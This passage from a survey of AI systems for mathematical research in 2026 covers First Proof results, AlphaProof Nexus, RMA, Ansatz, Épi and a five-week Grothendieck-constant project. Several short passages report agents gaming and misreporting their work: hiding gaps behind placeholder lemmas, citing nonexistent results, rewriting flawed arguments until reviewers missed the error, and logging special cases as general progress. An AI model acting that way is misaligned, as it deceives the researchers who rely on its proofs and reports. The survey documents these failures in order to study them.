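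Problem 6 illustrates the level of difficulty. It concerns networks in which every point is given a number and every link has a value, the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is ε-light if the links inside it account for at most a fraction ε of the total value of all links, whatever the numbers are. In a network of n points that are all linked to each other, a set of two or more points is ε-light exactly when it has at most εn points. The problem asks whether every network of n points has an ε-light set whose size is at least some fixed fraction of εn.

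Anyone could take part, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) confirms that the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers. Google DeepMind gave Aletheia the unaltered problem statements, ran it twice with different base models, and asked outside experts to judge whether each proof would be publishable after minor revisions. The table shows the verdicts that Feng and colleagues report, including their understanding of what experts thought of other attempts.

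| Problem | Aletheia, run A | Aletheia, run B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | No answer | |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | OpenAI: flawed |
| 3 | No answer | No answer | |
| 4 | No answer | No answer | OpenAI: correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | OpenAI: correct |
| 6 | No answer | No answer | OpenAI: correct; Cursor: correct |
| 7 | Seriously flawed | Correct | |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts | |
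| 9 | Correct | Correct | OpenAI: correct; GPT-5.2 Pro: correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | OpenAI: correct; GPT-5.2 Pro: correct; Gemini 3 Deep Think: correct |

DeepMind's headline figure of six correct answers counts the better of the two runs for each problem. The runs solved four and five individually, so reaching six required someone to know which proof to trust when they differed. OpenAI used an internal model and said people gave it some guidance, but not how much, so its five correct answers aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's six. Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported that its system solved problem 6 autonomously. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problems 9 and 10 in the organisers' own tests, where each model got one attempt and no follow-up questions.

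Problem 7 was the hardest that Aletheia solved. Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers, had included it as an open problem in his 2023 book and had since solved it with two colleagues. Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as on any earlier problem and found a different proof, which DeepMind's researchers considered worth a separate paper.

First Proof is good evidence that these systems could prove new lemmas in early 2026. But Abouzaid and colleagues point out that it covers only "the final and most well-specified stage" of research. Most of the lemmas came from larger works whose main results they thought AI systems could not yet prove. Recognising that a particular lemma was the crucial step had taken considerable effort, which the systems did not have to repeat. For the second batch, the organisers graded the answers themselves and admitted four systems: ChatGPT 5.5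 Pro and three harnesses from university teams.

### Letting Lean do the checking

If most of the proofs the Verifier accepts are wrong, Lean could check them instead. A second Google DeepMind team built AlphaProof Nexus to do this. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested two main versions of it in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026).

Both start from a Lean file that states the theorem, followed by "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In the basic agent, a model edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model. When a session ends without a complete proof, the model writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and the next session continues from there. Many copies of the agent run in parallel without exchanging anything.

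The full agent adds AlphaProof, the older DeepMind prover, which the model can call to fill a gap or to show that a proposed step is false. It also adds a shared database of unfinished proofs. Lean can't measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so a cheaper model compares seven at a time and ranks them by how promising they look. The harness converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. New sessions usually start from highly rated proofs, with a bonus for those that few sessions have tried.

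The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had by then stated in Lean, with up to 3,000 sessions for each, and it solved nine. It also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44. A Gemini model had selected the 492 as interesting but not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Aarhus University describes the runs as taking hours or days. Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician there, identified suitable problems, validated solutions and helped turn the Lean proofs into readable ones.

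Two of the nine Erdős results answer parts of problem 12, from 1970. The aim is to find an infinite set of whole numbers, as dense as possible, in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. For the first part, the set must have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks and assigned a different odd prime to each. Every number in a block is a multiple of the block's prime p, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Suppose a is in the block, b is in a later one, and c is another member larger than a. Then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by p, so it isn't a multiple of p and can't be a multiple of a. If all three numbers are in the same block, they lie within 10% of each other, so b + c is between 2a and 3a and again can't be a multiple of a.

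The agent's own proof is more complicated. It also ensures that no block contains three evenly spaced numbers, to exclude b + c = 2a, which is unnecessary because a is the smallest of the three. Lean checks whether each step is valid, not whether the proof needs it. The problem may also have been easier than one would expect after 56 years. After the team shared the solutions, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both parts.

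Lean doesn't check that a formal statement matches what people meant. The agent found proofs for problems 125 and 741(i) that relied on an unintended meaning of "density". The team corrected the statements, and the agent solved the new versions. The agent also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real numbers, when Green had meant complex ones. A numerical search then suggested a small counterexample to the intended version, people stated it in Lean, and the agent proved it.

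On problems it failed to solve, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that merely reworded the theorem, and left "sorry" as the lemma's proof. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also left gaps that it described as known results from the literature, which turned out not to exist. Aletheia had much the same faults, but here Lean prevented them from passing as proofs.

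The successful searches cost a few hundred dollars per problem, not counting the money spent on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the basic agent 100 times on each of the nine solved problems, and it solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on problems 125 and 138, but cost roughly twice as much on the others. The comparison covers only problems the full agent had solved, so the basic agent might also have solved some that the full one missed. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent with smaller Gemini models, so the quality of the model apparently mattered more than the system built around it.

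### Ryu's conversation with GPT-5

In October 2025, a few months before these studies, Jang and Ryu, two mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, settled a better-known question by talking to a chatbot, GPT-5 Pro. They describe how they did it in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025).

Nesterov's method, from 1983, finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking downhill steps that build up momentum. Mathematicians knew that the function's value approaches the minimum quickly. But if the bottom of the bowl is flat, there are many lowest points, and nobody had proved that the method settles on one of them instead of drifting forever.

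Ernest Ryu and Uijeong Jang began with a simpler version in which the steps merge into a smooth curve X(t) that satisfies

X″ + (3/t) X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

GPT-5 Pro produced many arguments, and about 80% of them were wrong. Ryu and Jang threw out the wrong ones, kept a consistent set of facts they knew to be true, and asked the model to develop the promising ideas, including some that were only partly right. They also decided when an approach was exhausted. In the terms of Li and colleagues' cycle, the two mathematicians maintained the research state and supplied most of the judgement, while the model did most of the execution, including the final proof.

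That proof is short. For any lowest point z, let

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|²,

where f* is the minimum value. Earlier work had shown that this quantity never increases, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the curve keeps returning close to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Subtracting one quantity from the other cancels the complicated terms and leaves

t h′ + 2h = E_z₁ − E_z₂, with h = |X − z₁|² − |X − z₂|².

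The right side approaches a limit, so h does too. But h is close to −|z₁ − z₂|² whenever the curve is near z₁, and close to +|z₁ − z₂|² whenever the curve is near z₂. Both can hold only if z₁ = z₂.

Ryu and several others had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. Most previous work had tried to bound certain integrals, an approach that works if the 3 in the equation is replaced by a larger number. Ryu and Jang suspect that at exactly 3 the integrals may be infinite, in which case the approach could not have worked.

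They announced the result for the smooth curve on October 21 and the result for Nesterov's actual method on October 24. To prove the second result, they gave the model their finished proof of the first and asked it to adapt the ideas, so the work was cumulative on a small scale. When they asked GPT-5 and later versions to prove the second result directly, the models failed.

The messy conversation may not have been necessary for the first result. James R. Lee wrote a single prompt from which GPT-5 Pro produced a correct proof on the third attempt. The prompt ends by suggesting that the model consider pairs of points to which the curve might keep returning. Jang and Ryu call this a mild hint, but Lee wrote it after they had announced their result, and it leads toward the comparison that the experts had missed.

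Their filtering also let through a flawed argument. An early version of the paper included partial results for values of the constant from 1 up to 3. They checked the model's argument for these results less carefully because it looked like a natural extension of the main proof, and they missed an error that invalidated all of it.

### What carried over

Within a single problem, the automated systems build on earlier work. Aletheia revises earlier drafts. AlphaProof Nexus goes further by letting later sessions use lemmas that earlier ones proved. Its full version also keeps a list of all the intermediate claims that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so later sessions don't have to settle them again.

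The database of shared results helped only when it coordinated several workers. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the full agent with just one worker, which drew its starting points from the database. This version did worse than the basic agent, which continued from its own last file.

The agents carried almost nothing from one problem to the next. Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems were separate tasks, and solving one didn't make the next any easier. Problem 12 has two parts, and the second asks for a much denser set, so a mathematician who solved the second part would also have solved the first. AlphaProof Nexus treated the two as unrelated theorems and found similar constructions for both, each from scratch.

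When one result led to another, people usually made the connection. After Aletheia solved problem 1051, mathematicians extended the theorem to products of more terms and asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one with only a rough argument. The mathematicians then weakened one of the assumptions, proved the theorem properly and found examples showing that it could not be improved. This work became a research paper, which the original solution would not have been. In the eigenweights paper, too, a person decided to go from type A to type C and then to type D. Neither Aletheia nor AlphaProof Nexus had anywhere to record that a solved problem suggested a new one. Systems that store the state of a whole project began to appear in May 2026.

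## May to October 2026: systems that store the state of a project

*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) argues that long proof attempts fail more often because the agent loses track of its earlier work than because the model can't produce a valid next step. The agent forgets which lemma is still unproved, or why an earlier approach failed, and produces a proof that looks complete but has a gap. Four other systems from 2026 start from a similar diagnosis. All of them store the research state outside the model's context window, but they differ in what they record and who can change the record.

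One could test the diagnosis by giving the same model the same budget with different kinds of memory. Only Zhao and colleagues ran a well-matched comparison of this sort. The other teams mostly measured whole systems, which added more computation, more reviewing and sometimes a human partner along with the memory.

### One gap in a proof, from discovery to repair

For each problem, RMA (Research Math Agents) stores separate records, sorted by type: versions of the proof, issues (gaps and errors), earlier attempts, notes on the literature, definitions, ideas for new directions, and evaluations. It works in rounds, at most six in the tests. In each round, a critic looks for issues, a solver repairs up to five of them, and another model call searches the literature. A further call simulates a meeting of mathematicians to plan the next steps, and the system revises the proof according to that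 plan.

Each of these calls receives only part of the store. Software called the orchestrator builds a context of at most 60,000 tokens for each call, containing its instructions and task, the current proof, the records linked to the task, and some recent output. If the context exceeds the limit, the orchestrator drops whole records from the end of the list, so the model never receives a truncated lemma.

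An invented run on Erdős's theorem about primes and powers of two can show how the parts work together. Suppose a draft tries to prove the theorem with two lemmas. Lemma 1 states that there are infinitely many odd numbers n such that, for every k, n − 2ᵏ is divisible by at least one of the primes 3, 5, 7, 13, 17 and 241. Lemma 2 concludes that n − 2ᵏ is never prime. That doesn't follow, because n − 2ᵏ could equal one of those primes, such as 7.

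The critic combines four checks. A model call looks for gaps three times, and RMA keeps only those found in at least two runs. Another call checks whether the proof is complete. A separate call checks whether the proof answers the intended question, which Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems often failed to do. An ordinary program identifies which claims depend on others. Here the gap finder should report a logical leap in Lemma 2 and mark it as critical, because the theorem fails without that step.

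RMA then ranks the issues by severity, from P0 for a gap that invalidates the main result to P3 for poor notation. If two issues are equally severe, it prioritizes the one that more unfinished claims depend on. The gap in Lemma 2 is P0, so the solver works on it in the same round.

The solver returns the passage to replace, the new text and a reason, and has to leave the rest of the proof unchanged. A good repair is to require that n also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 31. A power of two leaves remainder 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, so n − 2ᵏ leaves 2, 1, 30, 26 or 18. The six primes leave 3, 5, 7, 13, 17 and 24, so n − 2ᵏ can't equal any of them.

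The software inserts the patch if it can locate the old passage unambiguously, and closes the issue without checking the repair. The critic checks it in the next round, when it rereads the whole proof. If the solver used the new condition in Lemma 2 but did not add it to Lemma 1, where the proof chooses n, the critic opens a new issue and the solver then edits Lemma 1. RMA declares the theorem proved only when the proof passes the completeness check and no critical issue is open. If it gets stuck, it records the strongest partial result it has and leaves the rest marked as open.

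### Separate records or a summary

To test the store, Zhao and colleagues built a version of RMA that keeps its memory as a summary instead of separate records. The model (Claude Opus 4.8), prompts, tools, stopping rule and limit of $100 per problem stayed the same. Both versions attempted 30 research questions that earlier papers had answered. Mathematicians who didn't know which version had written which proof passed 25 from the full system and 16 from the version with summaries. (In the five-week project that the next section covers, repeated summaries lost an important caveat.)

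This is the best evidence so far that structured memory helps, but it is thin. The verdicts differed on 17 problems, and 13 of those favoured the full system. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.049. If one of those 13 had gone the other way, the probability would be 0.14. Automatic scores from three language models, one of them Opus 4.8 itself, also favour the full system, and the gap persisted across three repeated runs.

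The table gives these scores for several versions of RMA on the same problems. Researchers call such tests ablations because each removes or weakens one part of a system.

| Version | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full RMA | 8.5 |
| Summary instead of separate records | 6.6 |
| Memory of the last round only | 4.8 |
| No memory between rounds | 2.6 |
| Whole store, cut off at the context limit | 5.7 |
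| Whole store in every call, with no limit | 3.4 |
| Full memory, but repairs in order of discovery | 5.4 |
| Simple loop of criticism and revision | 4.5 |

The simple loop receives the problem, its own last draft and a few recent ones. RMA without memory did worse than this loop, so the critics, meetings and rankings didn't help when each round started from scratch. Some of the other low scores have more than one cause. For instance, when every call received the whole store, 45 requests exceeded the context window and failed. Several rows also come from a single run.

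RMA's advantage doesn't seem to come from more computation. On the ten problems of First Proof's second batch, RMA and the simple loop used the same model with a budget of $1,850 each, and RMA passed eight problems while the loop passed four. A separate RMA run that cost $3,571 also passed eight. But RMA and the loop differ in their whole design, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results comes from memory.

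### Failures that someone can use later

A record of a failed approach is most useful if it explains what went wrong. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps such records in a workspace shared by a mathematician and a team of agents. The user begins by discussing the problem with a coordinator agent. In one example, the user uploads a paper on the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can be moved around a corner. The coordinator points out which variants are still open and asks whether the user wants to prove a known bound optimal or find any new bound. It then proposes goals, which the user edits and approves.

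Each goal gets one or more workstreams, with their own agents, files and written report. Margin notes in the report record where claims came from, such as a paper or a suggestion by the user. A workstream can't mark its report as finished until every reviewer agent approves it. If that never happens, the report stays in the workspace with a warning.

This helped when the mathematician Marc Lackenby tried the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. One can define a group by giving generators and relations between them. For example, one generator a with the relation a⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements, and removing the relation makes the group infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a finite definition in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

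One workstream tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. The first result was a proof that a reviewer agent had already rejected. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's objection he realised that he could fill the gap, so the answer is yes. He saw the draft only because the system had kept rejected work.

The workstream that produced the draft had also changed direction. Its agents first looked for definitions without the required property and found some. They noted that this didn't settle the question, since the same group can have other definitions, and prepared to stop with a sharper conjecture. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that might prove the original claim, and they switched to it.

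Other users liked how quickly the system worked through bad ideas. Semon Rezchikov said he could easily have spent a week on an approach it led him to abandon. Some testers found it less useful. Zheng and colleagues say current models are far worse than people at deciding what to do when a plan runs into unexpected trouble.

The system scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. But the system could run for up to 48 hours with no limit on tokens, while the base model had a fixed allowance and different tools. The system also worked without a user, so the test did not measure the collaboration that the workspace was built for. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version without the stored history.

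*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research harness that records failures in more detail. Many agents propose strategies in parallel, and others try to refute them. Models then combine the proposals in small groups, typically reducing 32 to 16, then 8, 5 and 1. Each objection stays attached to the proposal it concerns, so a majority of favourable reviews isn't enough to override it.

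A "readiness gate" checks whether a strategy is concrete enough to turn into a proof plan. The strategy's central lemmas must be stated exactly, but they don't need proofs yet. The harness then divides the proof into sections and records which depend on which, so that agents can work on independent sections at the same time. If a section fails, the agents redo only that section, but they go back to looking for strategies if the main idea fails.

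Colosseum also keeps a directory of lemmas, references, observations and failed approaches. An entry for a failed approach records exactly where it failed and under what conditions a variant might still work, details that were missing from the imagined note "Auxiliary primes: superseded by Flach's method".

In one run, Colosseum used this directory over 15 rounds of exploration on Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and an OpenAI model disproved this in 2026. Lin and colleagues later gave the problem to Colosseum, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. It arrived at the central idea of that disproof and wrote a 22-page draft. They say the directory carried partial results and failed attempts from round to round. That is plausible, but they report no run without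 the directory, and 15 separate attempts might also have found the idea.

### Graphs of facts and of attempts

Ansatz, a system mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps results and attempts in two connected graphs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploration graph, which contains plans, obstacles, counterexamples and dead ends. Its links record, for instance, that one finding refutes another or that one problem reduces to another. A curator agent marks plans as open, active, blocked, dead or closed, and estimates how promising they are. When a new finding links to an old entry, the software marks the curator's assessment as out of date. This gives the agents a reason to revisit old work, but only if one of them notices and records the connection.

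The fact graph contains only claims that a separate verifier agent has accepted, each with its proof and the earlier claims it uses. If the main agent later withdraws a claim, the software also removes everything that depends on it. In Wiles's project, a fact graph would have shown in the fall of 1993 exactly which results relied on the faulty step, although someone would still have had to find the error. Prove2Me, covered in a later section, also works with a graph of theorems.

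Agents are poor judges of their own work. In one version of Jiang and colleagues' system, the agents that wrote the proofs also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier later examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so this isn't an error rate for the whole graph. Zheng and colleagues found problems with separate reviewers too. An agent that couldn't repair an argument sometimes rewrote it until the reviewers could no longer see the error. In other cases the writer and the reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with every round.

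Jiang and colleagues count ten passes out of ten for Ansatz on First Proof's second batch. Nine are full solutions that Ansatz's own verifier accepted, and the tenth is a partial answer. No human experts graded them. Scores can vary with the graders. For example, the organisers' referees passed five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers, while the mathematicians recruited by Zhao and colleagues passed three for the same system.

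Two of the ten problems show that a stored state can let a system resume its work but doesn't guarantee a solution. Ansatz spent almost six hours on a problem in metric geometry, accepted 467 facts and ran out of time. It later resumed from those facts and finished in about two more hours, after an operator made it consult a model about its overall strategy. On a problem about Bernoulli variables, it continued for another 27 hours and accumulated 4,102 facts, but never solved it. According to the organisers' referees, a harness from ETH Zurich solved that problem within the official 24-hour limit.

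The ablations don't show that the fact graph helped. With an ordinary notebook in its place, Ansatz solved eight problems, compared with ten for the full system. It solved seven without the exploration graph and the curator, six when agents reviewed their own work, and six when the main agent could not consult a model about strategy. But the full system had ten worker agents instead of five and was allowed extra time on two problems. Jiang and colleagues say that it is "not a matched control". Before the extra time, the full system had solved the same eight problems as the version with the notebook.

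Ansatz can also search its other projects for results, dead ends and lessons, which the systems in the previous section couldn't do. It must prove a recalled claim again before using it. Agents searched other projects 315 times during the second batch, but the counts don't show whether anything they found was used in a proof.

Outside the benchmark, Ansatz produced full solutions to five open problems and partial results on seven others. Four of the full solutions have Lean proofs. One of these concerns a conjecture that Robert Jamison made in the 1980s about trees, which are connected networks without loops. He conjectured that among all trees with n points, the one whose connected parts are largest on average is always a "caterpillar", in which every point lies on a central path or next to it. Mathematicians had verified this for up to 24 points, and Ansatz proved it for every n. The archived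 records don't cover these projects, so they can't show what the graphs contributed.

The same team built Ansätze, a website where mathematicians can inspect, correct and continue such work. It shows separately whether a run has finished, whether a model accepted the argument, whether Lean checked it, and whether the Lean statement matches the original question. It can also trace errors through a manuscript. In a demonstration with prewritten reviews, a manuscript uses the false lemma that the product of two odd numbers is even to prove a theorem that odd squares are even. The theorem's proof is correct given the lemma, so a review of that proof alone finds no error, but the website marks the theorem as blocked by the lemma.

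### A memory for record-breaking searches

*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AlphaEvolve, because most of its tasks have an evaluator that scores each attempt, but it also keeps the kind of record that AlphaEvolve's database lacked. At the end of each session the agent writes a handover note with its findings, the current state and the next steps. Code and detailed notes stay in files, while short lessons and dead ends go into a searchable memory. The agent starts the next session with the relevant entries and opens the files when it needs them.

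Each method has its own branch in a version-controlled repository, so the agent can return to any saved version. When it abandons a branch, it writes down why. A different model reviews the scores and the approaches tried so far, and judges whether the agent's account of its progress is justified. The evaluator and the smallest improvement that counts stay fixed throughout.

In a few days, Épi set 120 records, of which 100 are constructions and 20 are numerical bounds. All but three of the constructions pack shapes into a container, and the gains are often small. In one case, Épi shortened the side of a triangle holding 34 pentagons from 12.9814 to 12.9756, starting from a published arrangement. Such records don't necessarily require a memory, since the much simpler $28 script described earlier broke ten packing records.

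Épi's more interesting results are bounds on the Cohn–Elkies method, which gives upper limits on how densely spheres can fill space. Mathematicians wanted to know in which dimensions the method can give the exact density. In 10 dimensions, another method had already given an upper limit of 0.05624, in the usual units. Épi proved that the Cohn–Elkies method can never give a limit below 0.05643, so it can't give the exact density in 10 dimensions. It can't in 11 dimensions either.

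Épi also proved a new case of Tuza's conjecture, from 1981. The conjecture says that if at most k triangles can be chosen from a network without any two sharing a link, then all its triangles can be destroyed by removing at most 2k links. Épi's case covers networks with eight points that are all linked to one another, plus any number of outer points linked only to those eight. The outer points may attach in at most three different ways, not counting points with fewer than two links, which belong to no triangle. Zijian Zeng had proved the case of two ways earlier in 2026.

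The proof relies on Zeng's method for reducing infinitely many networks to a finite number. Every triangle uses at least one of the 28 links among the eight central points, so a set of triangles that share no links can contain at most 28. Zeng had shown that once 28 outer points attach in the same way, adding more such points changes neither of the two numbers in the conjecture. That leaves 872 patterns of attachment. Earlier theorems cover 312 of them, and Épi found a computer-checkable certificate for each of the other 560.

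Huang and colleagues did not run Épi without its memory, so these results can't show how much the memory mattered. They compared a lighter version, Épi-turbo, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 30 tasks that ask for a program to solve problems such as vehicle routing. Both used GPT-6 Astra with a budget of $20 per task. Épi-turbo had a total score of 53.96 to Codex's 51.21 and cost 36% less, but its advantage came mainly from faster programs. Of the 119 test cases that allowed a direct comparison, Codex found the better solution in 61 and Épi-turbo in 18. The team had switched off the independent review because it wasn't worth using on short tasks.

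### Strong models in simple loops

Switching to a stronger model can provide much of the improvement that a harness does. The organisers of SOOHAK, a benchmark with 40 unpublished problems at this level, tested RMA themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 12.5% of the problems alone and 42.5% inside RMA, while GPT-5.5 solved 35% with no such harness.

The gap is larger on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Lin and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of them alone and 54.0% inside Colosseum. GPT-5.6 Pro alone proved 68.0%. Colosseum exceeded that, with 71.0%, only when the team ran it once with each of two Gemini models and used further model calls to choose between the proofs.

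Human referees graded five systems on First Proof's third batch in October 2026. They judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers correct, and nine from ProofCouncil's author-critic pair. Ansatz, now using GPT-6 Astra for its workers, also solved nine, but by its own verifier's count. It spent more tokens on the remaining problem than on any other and still failed, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved it. (GPT-6 Astra could search the web and Ansatz could not.)

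These results support the simple approach of running the best available model in a loop, keeping plain notes and waiting for the next model. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus worked in much this way and did well. Simple set-ups can also be far cheaper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers to the second batch cost $117 in total, against $1,850 for RMA, though far fewer of them passed.

The case for structure is that a harness can still improve a given model, as RMA did in its comparisons with the simple loop and with summaries. Stronger models will also still need memory, since a project that runs for weeks won't fit in any current context window. The available comparisons provide little evidence about projects of that length. RMA's tests ended after six rounds, Ansatz's ablations covered problems that mostly took the full system less than an hour and a half, and every benchmark fixed the goal in advance.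 Notes that work in these tests may not be enough for a project that lasts weeks and changes goals.

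## June and July 2026: five weeks on the Grothendieck constant

One project that lasted weeks and changed its goal ran from June 16 to July 24, 2026. Li and colleagues, seven computer scientists at the University of Texas, Princeton and the University of California, Los Angeles, built a harness around publicly available models and set it to work on the Grothendieck constant, whose value has been an open question since 1953. They obtained a new lower bound and published a detailed account of what went wrong, which makes the project especially useful to study.

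### Signs and arrows

Given a table of numbers, we choose a sign, +1 or −1, for every row and every column. We then multiply each entry by the signs of its row and column and add up the results. The aim is to make this total as large as possible. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best total is 2. For large tables, finding the best signs is extremely hard.

The standard way around this is to replace each sign with an arrow of length 1, and each product of two signs with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Computers can solve this version efficiently. Its best total is at least as large as the best total with signs, because arrows along a single line give the same products as signs. In the small example, four arrows spaced 45 degrees apart give a total of about 2.83, or 1.41 times the best total with signs.

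Alexandre Grothendieck proved that this ratio never exceeds a certain fixed number, however large the table is. The smallest such number is the Grothendieck constant, K_G, which measures how far the answer to the easy problem can exceed the answer to the hard one.

Lower bounds on K_G came from tables with a large ratio. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Davie and Reeds independently reached 1.6769…, and nobody improved on this until 2026, when two papers raised it by about 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻¹². Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that K_G is at most 1.7822… and conjectured that this was the exact value. Four mathematicians disproved the conjecture in 2011, but their argument didn't show how much smaller K_G is. The first explicit improvements appeared in June 2026. Steven Heilman's *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) lowered Krivine's bound by about 1 × 10⁻⁵. Li, Saha and colleagues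 (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵*, lowered it by about 6 × 10⁻⁵ with a search guided by AI agents. Nobody yet knew whether the first decimal of K_G was 6 or 7.

### How rounding gives an upper bound

Every upper bound on K_G comes from a rounding scheme, a method for turning arrows back into signs. The simplest scheme chooses a random plane through the origin and gives each arrow +1 or −1 according to the side it lies on. If the cosine of the angle between two arrows is t, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin t. For arrows 60 degrees apart, t is 0.5 and the average is 1/3.

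If this average were always the same multiple of t, the signs would keep the same fraction of the total for every table. But arcsin is curved:

arcsin t = t + t³/6 + …

Krivine solved this by first replacing the arrows with others, chosen so that the curve cancels out. This works only up to a certain strength, γ, which depends on the scheme. The signs then give a fraction 2γ/π of the arrows' total, so K_G is at most π/(2γ). For a random plane, γ is about 0.8814, which gives Krivine's bound of 1.7822.

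Other schemes divide space along curved surfaces, and may divide it differently for rows and columns. Each has its own curve,

H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + b₅t⁵ + …,

and a good scheme has a large b₁ and very little else. One can also mix schemes by choosing one of several at random and using it for the whole table. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev proved that mixtures in enough dimensions come as close as one likes to the true K_G, so in principle nobody needs to look at any other kind of scheme.

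Before the five-week project began, the team had found a new scheme in conversation with GPT-5.5-Pro, an OpenAI model. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that contains the proofs, calls it the cubic–quintic scheme. It is the limit of schemes in more and more dimensions, and it lowers the upper bound to 1.7818…. For a random plane, b₁ is 1 and b₃ is 1/6. The cubic–quintic scheme removes almost all of the curve, since the absolute values of its coefficients from b₃ to b₂₅₁ sum to only about 0.00001. But it also lowers b₁ to 0.8816, so γ rises only from 0.88137 to 0.88155. The AI system's own search later failed because of the same trade-off.

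### The harness and its records

The harness had four parts. A reasoning model, GPT-5.5-Pro and later GPT-5.6-Sol, did the mathematics in ordinary prose, chose what to work on and proposed experiments. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote and ran the programs the reasoning model requested. The team put instructions in a file called the bulletin, which the agents read periodically, so the team could steer the project without stopping it. Session reports, with code, proofs and explanations, served as the long-term memory.

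Up to five sessions ran at once. Each began with a call to the reasoning model, which read the reports and the bulletin and proposed a direction. In the next few calls, it could only plan how to pursue that direction. The team added this step because the model tended to lose track of the wider project. In up to 12 further calls, it could also request computations. Searches used ordinary rounded numbers. For anything meant as a proof, the coding agent repeated the calculation in interval arithmetic, which tracks a range guaranteed to contain the true value.

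The harness kept transcripts and experiments in an archive and gave each new session a much shorter summary as its working memory. It rewrote this summary about 200 times.

The project took about 240 sessions and 2,091 calls to the reasoning model. The calls used about 152 million tokens and cost roughly $5,400, not counting the coding agent, which ran on a flat-rate subscription. The team wrote about 40 instructions, one for every six sessions. At the start, they also supplied the relevant literature, the cubic–quintic scheme with the software for certifying it, and a problem statement that suggested directions for both bounds.

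### Six failures and the start of a seventh

The system first looked for a better upper bound. It raised γ to about 0.882 but could not get further. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ways to improve on this, and all of them failed because every change that cancelled the unwanted cubic term also reduced b₁. The system recorded and labelled each failure, then started on a seventh variation of the same search.

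In session 18 the team told the system to turn the failures into a theorem instead. If no scheme can have a γ above some ceiling Γ, then Naor and Regev's theorem implies that K_G is at least π/(2Γ), so a proof that the search had to fail would give a new lower bound. Li and colleagues point out that this instruction contained no new mathematics. Their problem statement had suggested the idea from the outset, and the system had collected the evidence it needed without making the connection.

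In the same session in which it received the instruction, the system identified Naor and Regev's theorem as the right tool and proved a first ingredient that holds in every dimension. It also identified the remaining gap, which was that the upper bounds it could prove covered too few schemes.

### Fourteen sessions on special cases

Within days the system had proved a ceiling of about 0.8866 for two-dimensional schemes. The same ceiling for all schemes would have given a lower bound of about 1.772, but the argument needed to cover mixtures and any number of dimensions, and the proof did not extend to them. The system worked on this gap in fourteen of the sessions between 32 and 51. Each time, it reduced the gap to a smaller lemma, proved the lemma in a special case and left the general argument unfinished. It saved the special cases to memory as progress, so the record kept improving even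 though the main problem was no closer to being solved.

These sessions were still useful because the system checked the constants in Naor and Regev's theorem against the original paper and calculated that any general ceiling below 0.93669 would beat Davie and Reeds's bound. The two-dimensional ceiling was much lower than that, so a far cruder argument would beat the bound as long as it covered every scheme.

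The team then intervened a second time. They told the system to stop refining the two-dimensional result and spend several sessions on theory alone, because the project needed an idea that more computation would not supply. In session 55 the system mapped how the results of the previous weeks depended on one another and found that it had repeatedly made the mistake of recording special cases as general progress. The missing idea came in session 56.

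### A constraint that survives averaging

The earlier arguments had relied on nonlinear conditions, which can hold for two schemes and fail for their mixture. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy xy = 0, but at their midpoint xy is 1/4. A linear condition can't fail in this way, because the b₁ and b₃ of a mixture are the averages of the values for its parts. If every single scheme satisfies a linear inequality in b₁ and b₃, then so does every mixture and every limit of mixtures.

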